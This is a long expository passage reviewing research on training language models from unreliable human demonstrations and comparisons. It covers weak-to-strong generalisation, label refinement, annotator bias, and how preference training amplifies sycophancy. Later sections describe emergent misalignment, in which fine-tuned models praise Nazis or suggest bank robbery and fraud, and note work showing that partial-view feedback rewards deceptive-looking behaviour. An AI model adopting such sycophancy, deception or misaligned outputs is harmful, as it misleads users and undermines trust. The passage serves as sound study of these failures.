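Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy its supervisor and recover none of the gap. In practice, developers train on limited data for a short time, and the student seems to learn the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, which would let it outperform the supervisor. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on the language tasks, but a developer without correct answers couldn't find that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives theoretical support for not training a strong model too long on weak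 labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helps when the student's own answers are better than the supervisor's. On a question of values, it would presumably strengthen whatever stance the model learned in pretraining, whether or not anyone would endorse it.

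The type of mistake mattered as much as the number. In one test, the researchers kept the error rate fixed and changed only the pattern of errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they were flipped at random, but gained almost nothing when the supervisor was simple enough for the student to reproduce exactly. In an extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The confidence term raised it only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 previously.

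These tests may underestimate how readily models copy human demonstrators' errors. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but the supervisor was a small model, and pretraining hadn't taught the students to predict its errors. Pretraining does teach a model to predict what people write, including common misconceptions. A model that has read thousands of forum posts about blood thinners may learn demonstrator 10's mistake very easily.

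### Unreliable demonstrations in free text

Most of these experiments used labels or comparisons. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used unreliable written demonstrations, followed by comparisons that were also unreliable. This setup is closer to a developer's real situation, because people who can't write a good answer may not recognise one either.

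The study covers three tasks: school mathematics problems, SQL database queries, and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe ones that the model should refuse. The researchers used Gemma with two billion parameters, Mistral with seven billion and Llama 3 with 70 billion. Gemma supervised Mistral on mathematics and instructions, and Llama on SQL. Mistral supervised Llama on mathematics.

In each case, the smaller model trained on half of the dataset with good reference answers. It then wrote responses to the prompts in the other half, and these responses served as the unreliable demonstrations. A second copy of the smaller model learned to choose the better of two responses and supplied the unreliable comparisons.

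After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model outperformed its supervisor in all four pairings. But it still did much worse than the same model trained on the reference answers, because it had learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. So weak-to-strong generalisation occurs with free text too, but is just as incomplete there.

### Why preference training doesn't repair the damage

Developers would normally hope that preference training would correct these mistakes. Ye and colleagues tried DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, but it brought little or no improvement. On mathematics with Mistral as the student, accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four.

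The cause seems to be the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Methods of this kind look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward implied by the comparisons, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, the odds of one response against another are the old odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

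Suppose a model fine-tuned on poor demonstrations warns the friend about stopping warfarin 20% of the time and reassures her the other 80%. It is then trained on comparisons that favour one of the two answers by a reward difference of 1. The table gives the share of warnings after this training.

| Penalty | Annotators prefer the warning | Annotators prefer the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ($\beta = 3$) | 26% | 15% |
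| Weak ($\beta = 0.3$) | 88% | 1% |

A strong penalty for moving away from the demonstration-trained model limits the harm from bad comparisons, but it also preserves most of what the model learned from bad demonstrations. Weakening the penalty lets good comparisons correct those errors, but it also lets bad comparisons do serious damage.

The experiments show the same trade-off. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small model's comparisons with perfect ones, weaker penalties consistently gave better results. With unreliable comparisons, weak penalties lowered accuracy, and only a narrow range of strong ones improved it. DPO also worked with perfect comparisons when the demonstrations were still bad, so bad demonstrations alone don't make it fail.

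Three versions of DPO designed for noisy comparisons did little better, with the best reaching 35.3% after four rounds. The researchers point out that some of these methods assume random flips, but the small model's mistakes are systematic. They didn't test PPO, which trains a separate reward model, so the failure may not extend to every kind of preference training.

### Correcting the demonstrations instead

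*Iterative label refinement*, their alternative, uses the comparisons to edit the dataset. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it hasn't seen. On prompts it has seen, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorised.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
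4. Where the annotator prefers the new answer, replace the demonstration. In most of the experiments, the researchers replaced at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident judgments.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the revised dataset, discarding the earlier fine-tuned versions.

The last step avoids the dilemma over the penalty. It trains a new model from the pretrained one, so the new model doesn't inherit the earlier models' errors and can end up far from those models. A bad comparison can still do damage, but only by adding a worse demonstration to the dataset.

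Ye and colleagues argue that the dataset improves as long as the annotator chooses the better answer more than half the time. This needs one more condition. Let $a$ be the share of prompts where the new answer is right and the old one wrong, $b$ the share where the reverse is true, and $p$ the annotator's chance of choosing correctly. If every preferred answer goes in, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

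$$a\,p - b\,(1-p)$$

With $a = 12\%$, $b = 8\%$ and $p = 0.7$, the dataset gains six percentage points. It gains nothing at $p = 0.4$ and gets worse below that. The "more than half" rule is therefore safe when the new answers are at least as good as the old ones on average, but not otherwise. An average $p$ can also hide the fact that annotators usually choose wrongly in a subject where they share a misconception, and refinement would spread the mistake in that subject.

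On mathematics with Mistral as the student, accuracy changed as follows. "Best noise-resistant DPO" is the version that scored highest in the last round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Best noise-resistant DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement beat DPO in all four pairings, though the gain was modest and some of it disappeared in the last round. With perfect comparisons, the revised demonstrations became about as accurate as the model trained on correct answers, or more accurate, so the quality of the comparisons limits the method. Replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the models worse on every task, even though the new answers came from models that tend to outperform their training data. The researchers suspect that training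 repeatedly on unchecked model output caused the decline.

#### The test with people

To check whether these results held for human errors, Ye and colleagues hired online workers to write responses to 1,000 everyday instructions. The workers had one to two minutes for each response and weren't allowed to look anything up. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and described an unmapped woodland. Another worker later preferred a model's correct explanation, which replaced the original.

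The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on these responses and collected 1,000 quick comparisons per round for each method. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model steadily. DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly and then stalled, while DPO with a strong penalty improved it slowly. In both rounds, on more than 20% of the prompts, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. They chose fewer model answers in the second round, so corrections may eventually run out.

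This is better evidence about haste than about ignorance. The workers could probably have answered many of the prompts well with more time, and even when rushed they seemed to compare answers fairly reliably. Someone who doesn't know about mechanical valves would struggle both to write an answer and to compare answers. GPT-4o also judged the final models, and the hurried human answers were short, so part of the gain may come from added detail rather than corrected mistakes.

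Refinement would also correct minority views as if they were errors. If the people comparing answers think a friend should keep pressing, they will replace the responses of demonstrators 4 and 5 along with the dangerous ones. The study couldn't reveal this problem because its mathematics and SQL tasks have correct answers.

### Modelling what an annotator can know

Another approach keeps the unreliable judgments but changes how the developer interprets them. Demonstrators 7, 8 and 9, who played down the danger of stopping warfarin, may care about the friend's safety as much as anyone. They wrote what a caring person would write if a few months without the pills were harmless. A model that imitates them learns to give the same advice, but not the false belief that made the advice seem kind.

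Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea for people who evaluate a system's behaviour. They start from an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat the reward as favouring grasping rather than placing the hand in front of the ball.

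In simplified form, let $\lambda_j$ be the degree to which a response really has feature $j$, $\epsilon_j$ the degree to which the annotator believes it does, and $R_j$ how much the annotator values that feature. The response's real value to the annotator is $G$, but the annotator's feedback is $F$:

$$G = \sum_j \lambda_j R_j \qquad\qquad F = \sum_j \epsilon_j R_j$$

Suppose an annotator values kindness at +2 and serious harm at −10. A reassuring response that is both kind and seriously harmful should then score −8, but the annotator notices only the kindness and gives it +2. Standard training would use that score and reward the response. A developer who knows that the annotator missed the harm can infer only that kindness is worth +2, and still doesn't know the value of harm. If the annotator gives −8 to another response that they recognise as both kind and seriously harmful, the developer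 can work out that harm is worth −10 and correct the first score to −8.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the developer can recover the annotator's values completely if the features the annotator believed were present, taken across all the responses, cover the combinations that can occur. So annotators don't need to spot the danger in every response, as long as they have judged enough cases where they did understand it.

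It is difficult to find out what annotators believed. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people care about, and suggest building approximate belief models from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is purely theoretical and deals with feedback rather than demonstrations. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an earlier paper by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), gives a reason to try. It proves that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happened is guaranteed to favour behaviour that looks better than it is or that involves needless effort to impress them.

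*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop abstract, proposes a cruder approach that works with existing methods. It adjusts the standard formula for learning from comparisons to account for how well an annotator can judge each case. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* instead estimates one reliability score per worker, which can't reflect that the same person may be an excellent judge of tone and a poor judge of drug safety.

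Predicting where someone will go wrong is hard, though. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022), people who couldn't write SQL were asked to choose the right result for an example instead of checking the code, and they were right 72% of the time. The researchers then estimated an error tendency for each person and each subject area, and used these estimates to predict who would answer correctly. The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.185, compared with 0.20 for always predicting 72%. In such a case, asking a question that people can answer probably helps much more than modelling their mistakes afterwards.

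### Would hiring experts settle the matter?

A cardiologist wouldn't make demonstrator 10's mistake. Experts may still disagree with each other, however, as the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues did on all eight of their rating scales. (These are ratings; nobody asked the psychiatrists to write the responses they would have preferred.)

Psychiatrists disagreed most where a mistake could do the most harm. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the group's mean by 0.598 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 on those about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues identify suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, although the figure for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations was marginally higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant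 but small for a five-point scale.

The researchers trace the disagreement to differences in clinical priorities that emerged in the interviews. They doubt that more training or discussion would get the psychiatrists to agree, because some would have to give up a defensible view of good care. The scores show stable differences in standards. The most lenient psychiatrist gave a higher score than the strictest in 52% of ratings and a lower one in only 15%.

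Some of the gap may also come from the scale itself. On boundaries and disclaimers, a 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 is for one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. The lenient psychiatrist gave credit for the referral, while the strict one required the disclaimer. They disagree about what matters, but separate questions about the referral and the disclaimer would probably have produced much closer scores.

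The harm scales raise a similar doubt. A score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, and the strictest psychiatrist gave the highest average scores, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. By the rubric, this psychiatrist saw the least danger in the responses but also found them the least empathetic. Jafari and colleagues read the high harm scores as a sign that the psychiatrist saw the most danger, and they use this as evidence of a unified outlook. The interviews still support their main explanation, but these scores don't.

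The psychiatrists also lacked information about who would read each response and what happened afterwards. One said that the same response could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater might imagine a different person. Some of what looks like a difference in values may therefore be a difference in guesses about the user, which a fuller prompt could reduce.

Expert demonstrators would therefore probably remove many factual errors from the warfarin data but leave the disagreement over whether to press the friend or respect her decision. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which also collected clinicians' judgments on mental-health care, gives each annotator separate parameters in its preference model, partly to preserve differences between annotators.

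It is unclear how far the psychiatrists' disagreement generalises. All three trained in the United States, and they rated single replies to invented prompts on a new rubric. Each scored every response only once, so the study can't measure how often a psychiatrist would have given a different score on another day. That matters more for suicide and self-harm, where the extra disagreement is only about a tenth of a point, than for the boundaries scale, where one psychiatrist gave nearly every response the same score.

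## How preference training enlarges a bias in human data

Day-to-day variation in annotators' judgments weakens what a model learns from comparisons, but a bias that many annotators share can become much stronger in the trained model than it was in their judgments.

Suppose the user in the warfarin example asks the model to confirm that a few months without the pills must be harmless. One response agrees and another corrects the mistake. If 60% of annotators prefer the response that agrees, preference training can produce a model that agrees 98% of the time. Calculating the 98% takes two formulas, one that turns annotators' choices into a reward and one that gives the reward's effect on the model.

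### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that annotators' choices depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right]}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Developers choose the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If annotators prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$, the gap between the two scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a 60% preference gives $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

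A reward model fitted to annotators' pooled choices can't distinguish hesitation from disagreement. It learns the same reward gap between the two responses whether every annotator hesitates and picks the agreeable one six times in ten, or six annotators in ten always pick it and the other four never do.

### From the reward to the model

Preference training then maximises the penalised objective already described: the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence of the model $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$. To see why the best solution multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

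$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Training can't change the first term. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

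With a reward gap of $\ln 1.5$, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the share of agreeable responses at the optimum.

| Share before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

If the model starts from an even split, a weight of 1 reproduces the annotators' 60%, while a weight of 0.1 gives odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the odds by the same arithmetic, but preference training makes the sharpening part of the model, so sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't undo it.

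The 98% figure holds only if the reward model reproduces the annotators' percentages exactly, all agreeable responses share one score and all corrective responses another, and training reaches the optimum. The weight $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the model matches the annotators' preferences only if the penalty weight is 1 and the starting model is evenly split between the responses. Real starting models are rarely evenly split. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2, the model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, perhaps because the two differed in length. With no penalty, even a 51% preference becomes 100%. The researchers call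 it *preference collapse* when a minority preference almost disappears.

The proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied responses, so the optimal model matches the annotators' percentages. In tests on two models, this reduced the mismatch between model and reward by 29% and 41%. Matching these percentages is reasonable when annotators legitimately disagree, such as about whether to keep pressing the friend, but it is a poor goal when they make a factual mistake. The model would still confirm the user's false belief 60% of the time.

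### When training makes a model more sycophantic

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't, for instance because they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference training with a reward model.)

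Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging $g$ over the optimal model is the same as averaging $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model and dividing by $Z$. The change in the rate of agreement is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

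When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is how often the starting model agrees, and the bars mark average rewards. (The paper itself uses $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the penalty weight.) Under a strong penalty, sycophancy therefore increases if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrective ones (the *mean-gap condition*).

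In the 60/40 example with $\beta = 1$, the approximation predicts a rise of 10.1 percentage points, compared with an exact figure of 10. At $\beta = 0.1$ it predicts a rise of 101 points, which is impossible, so the condition is reliable only for small changes.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is near zero when the model almost always gives the right answer, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that such a model is effectively protected. That seems right when the penalty is strong. With a penalty weight of 1, a model's rate of agreement rises from 1% to only 1.5%, but with a weight of 0.1 it rises to 37%.

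A weak penalty can also reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential sharply raises the probability of rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. Starting from an even split, training with a penalty weight of 10 raises agreement to 51%, but a weight of 1 lowers it to 15% because the high-scoring corrections become much more likely.

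#### Where the reward gap comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a corrective one can create the gap in average reward. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement in these pairs is positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. For example, this happens if nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, which gives agreement 54% of the wins overall. If the choices don't fit the model, the gap and the average log-odds can have different signs.

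Annotators might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they didn't test this.

#### Testing the condition

The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored them. The responses written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

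So the reward favoured correction on most prompts, and the overall effect of training depends on both the number and size of the gaps. Some of the gap may also come from style, since an instruction to support the user probably produces a warmer tone.

The researchers next used *best-of-N sampling*, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. The set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, although a different language model wrote them. The researchers also found that a Llama 3 model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. This evidence is more independent but covers only one pair of models.

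#### A penalty for agreement

Their proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

where each $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses of that kind. In the 60/40 example, $\lambda$ is $\ln 1.5$, which cancels the agreeable response's advantage and leaves the model at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one keeps the model closest to the result of ordinary preference training.

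They haven't tested the penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which beliefs are false. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also doesn't address sycophancy the model already learned from its demonstrations.

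### How strongly annotators favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose between chatbot responses. GPT-4 described how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted the workers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature shifted the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. In the idealised calculation, a 56% preference, six points above even, still becomes 92% at a weight of 0.1.

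Truthful responses also had an advantage, and the two features can conflict. This may explain why optimising responses against the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 gave mixed results. Best-of-N sampling made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so pretraining and fine-tuning probably contributed too.

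Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the analysis on three datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Agrees less | Agrees more, without ties |
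|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

A 60% preference for agreement is therefore realistic for two of the three. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. On valid factual claims, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

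On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they report a margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, the highest for any kind of claim. Community Alignment was an exception, with a margin of −2.3, so annotators there slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The bias seems to depend a lot on who makes the comparisons and what they think their job is. Even where most agreement is deserved, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself.

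The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from another language model, not on these human choices. This second model, the grader, scored responses using a written rubric. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the grader favour sycophancy. Each value had one rubric that emphasised it and another that favoured its opposite.

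After 10 training steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000 (39.9% versus 36.9%). This steady growth fits the theory, but the effect is much smaller than a jump from 60% to 98%. Training probably stopped far short of the optimum, and a rubric also rewards things other than agreement. For 20 randomly chosen values, some differences were positive and others negative.

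### Random flips shrink the gap

Random errors in comparisons work differently. If each choice has a probability $\epsilon$ of being recorded the wrong way round, a true preference of $p$ appears in the data as

$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)$$

If 20% of choices are flipped, a 60% preference becomes 56%, and the reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A 95% preference becomes 77%, and its gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21. Every gap shrinks, but none changes sign unless more than half of the choices are flipped. The gaps for strong preferences shrink by a larger proportion, so a mild bias towards agreement can gain some weight relative to an obvious difference in quality.

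Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this shrinkage by training reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels flipped. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved for a small model when 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one at 33%. At 10% corruption, the share of pairs the models ranked correctly fell by less than a percentage point, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

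Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. The test reversed every label in the chosen group, so it resembles a systematic error on hard cases more than random noise.

Annotators may not notice such errors either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps.

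#### How much noise training tolerates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early experiment on full preference training, in which 10 percentage points more noise could lower a model's win rate by 30 points. The win rate is how often the trained model's response beats that of the model it started from.

Losses of that size occurred only when more than 40% of the comparisons were already wrong. Below 30% noise, adding another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, and training still helped at 45% noise. The researchers used DPO on T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, and simulated the annotators with a larger model. Strengthening the penalty generally didn't help.

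Newer theory explains why the damage comes so late. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model trained on $N$ comparisons ranks new pairs almost perfectly as long as the two kinds of example are well separated in its internal representations and

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

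where $\gamma$ measures how tightly each kind clusters. Beyond this limit, the error rate climbs towards 50%. The number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, so 40% noise takes about nine times as much data as 20%, and 45% takes about 36 times as much. A dataset of fixed size therefore copes well with moderate noise and then fails quite suddenly.

Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained Llama models on statements about an AI's behaviour. Accuracy fell sooner on a "desire to remove safety precautions", where the models separated the two sides less clearly, than on a behaviour they separated well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise reports that the predicted trend persisted when about a third of 300,000 simulated labels were flipped. The fit was slightly looser, probably because it takes more comparisons to average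 out noise.

#### Correcting for flips can enlarge a bias

A developer who knows the flip rate can remove its effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, where $y_w$ is the response recorded as preferred and $y_l$ the one recorded as rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

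The second term subtracts the expected contribution of flipped pairs. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the denominator is zero because the choices contain no information. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip vary between comparisons and proves that the best solution is the same as with clean data.

"Clean" here means free of flips, but clean data can still be biased. If 60% of recorded choices favour agreement and the developer assumes 20% were flipped, the corrected estimate of the true preference for agreement is $(0.6-0.2)/(1-0.4)$, or 67%. This raises the reward gap from $\ln 1.5$ to $\ln 2$. With an even starting split and a weight of 0.1, the optimal model then agrees 99.9% of the time.

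### Why ordinary preference data moves values so little

Preference training can amplify a bias, but in *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data usually changed models' stances less than fine-tuning did. The covariance formula explains most of this apparent conflict. A trait changes only if it correlates with reward, and the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets mostly differed in length, tone or style, not in stance.

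In the idealised theory, preference training can amplify a bias even when few pairs differ in stance. If one pair in 50 did, and annotators chose the supportive response in 60% of those pairs, the reward gap would still be $\ln 1.5$. But a reward model learns little from so few examples in a limited training run, and there is no gap if annotators choose each stance equally often. Bhatia and colleagues built data with a wide value gap, in which nearly every pair differed in stance and the same stance always won. The Bradley–Terry reward gap then has no upper limit, which fits the large shifts they saw with DPO.

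Their measure could also miss sycophancy, because it averages a model's stance over many questions. Shapira and colleagues note that annotators can favour responses that agree with the user, whichever side of an issue the user takes. A model trained on such choices might support immigration more with users who support it and oppose it more with users who oppose it, with no change in the average. To detect this, a researcher would have to ask the model the same question while posing as users with opposite views.

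## Wrong demonstrations that change behaviour outside their subject

A model trained on bad advice about warfarin is likely to give bad advice about warfarin, and perhaps about other drugs. In some experiments, models trained on wrong or harmful answers in one subject also began to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The users hadn't asked for flaws and the responses didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

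How often models give misaligned answers depends a lot on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original researchers saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on a wider set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

The same effect occurs in subjects other than code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers behaved normally. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers became misaligned in every subject, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. A model trained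 on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

The researchers counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Their data were free-text demonstrations, but a language model generated them and the mistakes were deliberate.

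### A character that explains the wrong answers

Pretraining text includes writing by careful doctors, con artists, satirists and internet trolls, and a model that predicts it well has to represent what kind of person is writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on wrong answers draws on these representations. A malicious or careless character is more likely than a careful assistant to give bad medical advice, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. The model then also takes on the character's habits in other subjects.

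A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model treats a whole dataset $D$ as the work of one character, either careful ($C$) or reckless ($R$). Each response $y_i$ to a prompt $x_i$ then changes the odds between the two:

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(C \mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(C)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, R)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, C)}$$

If the careful character is wrong 2% of the time and the reckless one 60%, each wrong response multiplies the odds of the reckless character by 30, and each right response multiplies them by about 0.41. In a large dataset, the reckless character becomes the better explanation once more than about 21% of the responses are wrong. For a malicious character who is wrong 95% of the time, the threshold is about 44%, because each right response is strong evidence against that character. These numbers are invented and fine-tuning doesn't literally perform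 this calculation, but the calculation gives a reason to expect a threshold that varies with the kind of mistake.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate *features*, some of which match recognisable concepts. They picked out the features that became most active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then raised or lowered them. The most influential one responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

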